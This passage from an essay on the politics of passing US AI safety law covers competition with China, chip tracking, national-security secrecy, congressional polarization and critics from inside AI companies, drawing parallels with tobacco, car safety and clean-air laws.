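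The argument from Chinese competition is strongest against a halt. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes the large AI companies as hostages of one another, since each may feel it has to follow a reckless rival. A federal law could free American companies from that pressure, but not from Chinese competition. The argument is much weaker against audits and incident reports, which need not slow companies down. Vermeer adds that an international race might be the greatest source of risk. If so, the rivalry is a reason to seek an agreement with China as well as an obstacle to a law.

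Scholars cited in Hatz's review suggest enforcing such an agreement by tracking advanced chips, which few companies can make, much as inspectors track uranium. But chips are harder to detect than uranium, and a stolen model is easy to copy.

National security can also justify regulation, as it did in 1946, but it tends to bring secrecy. *Issues in Science and Technology* recounts how the FBI and a House committee pursued atomic scientists who had lobbied for civilian control, while the government often denied their lawyers access to relevant information. In the 1990s, export limits on encryption led developers to build weak options into common standards, which left security holes for decades. The older safety movements relied on public hearings and leaked documents, and would have found classified evidence much harder to use.

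### More polarized parties

Hardly anyone in Congress voted against the car safety and clean air laws. The parties overlapped more then. The Pew Research Center counted more than 160 moderates in Congress in 1971–72 and about two dozen in 2022. Before 1975, ending a filibuster required two-thirds of the senators voting, a higher threshold than today's, but senators seldom filibustered ordinary bills.

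Safety laws can still pass by wide margins when they don't divide the parties. In 2016 the House voted 403 to 12 to strengthen chemical regulation, and the Senate agreed by voice vote. The chemical industry supported that law, partly because it limited states' power to regulate chemicals. An AI law that all the AI companies opposed would be harder to pass.

AI had not become a clearly partisan issue by late 2026. The Senate voted almost unanimously against blocking state AI laws, and Republicans sponsored several safety bills, which suggests that a broad majority is possible. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that this could change once AI safety becomes one party's cause, as happened with climate change. President Trump's opposition makes that more likely.

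Polarization could also weaken a law after it passes. Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 as problems appeared. A first AI law will probably contain more mistakes than that act did, and a divided Congress may be unable to fix them.

### Critics from inside the companies

S.J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped the company play down the dangers of smoking. He later broke with it and wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay." Most insiders who exposed the tobacco industry spoke up long after the damage was clear, whereas AI insiders began much earlier. August reports that in 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare a way to pause development. Nader did not have support on that scale from General Motors engineers when he campaigned for car safety.

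This helps a law pass, because opponents can't easily say that such critics don't understand the technology. Opponents also can't easily dismiss warnings about the technology's enormous power as advertising when they come from people who quit and give up their shares, though they can make that argument about other warnings.

The industry's ties to researchers can also work against regulation. Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article by 17 scholars who wanted strong evidence before any far-reaching AI policy. Five of the scholars, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

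Regulators may depend less on company experts than expected. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on federal AI policy and found that businesses supplied no more technical information than other commenters, and that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research. But public comments contain only what people choose to submit. AI companies control unreleased models and internal test results, and a former employee's knowledge of them soon goes out of date.
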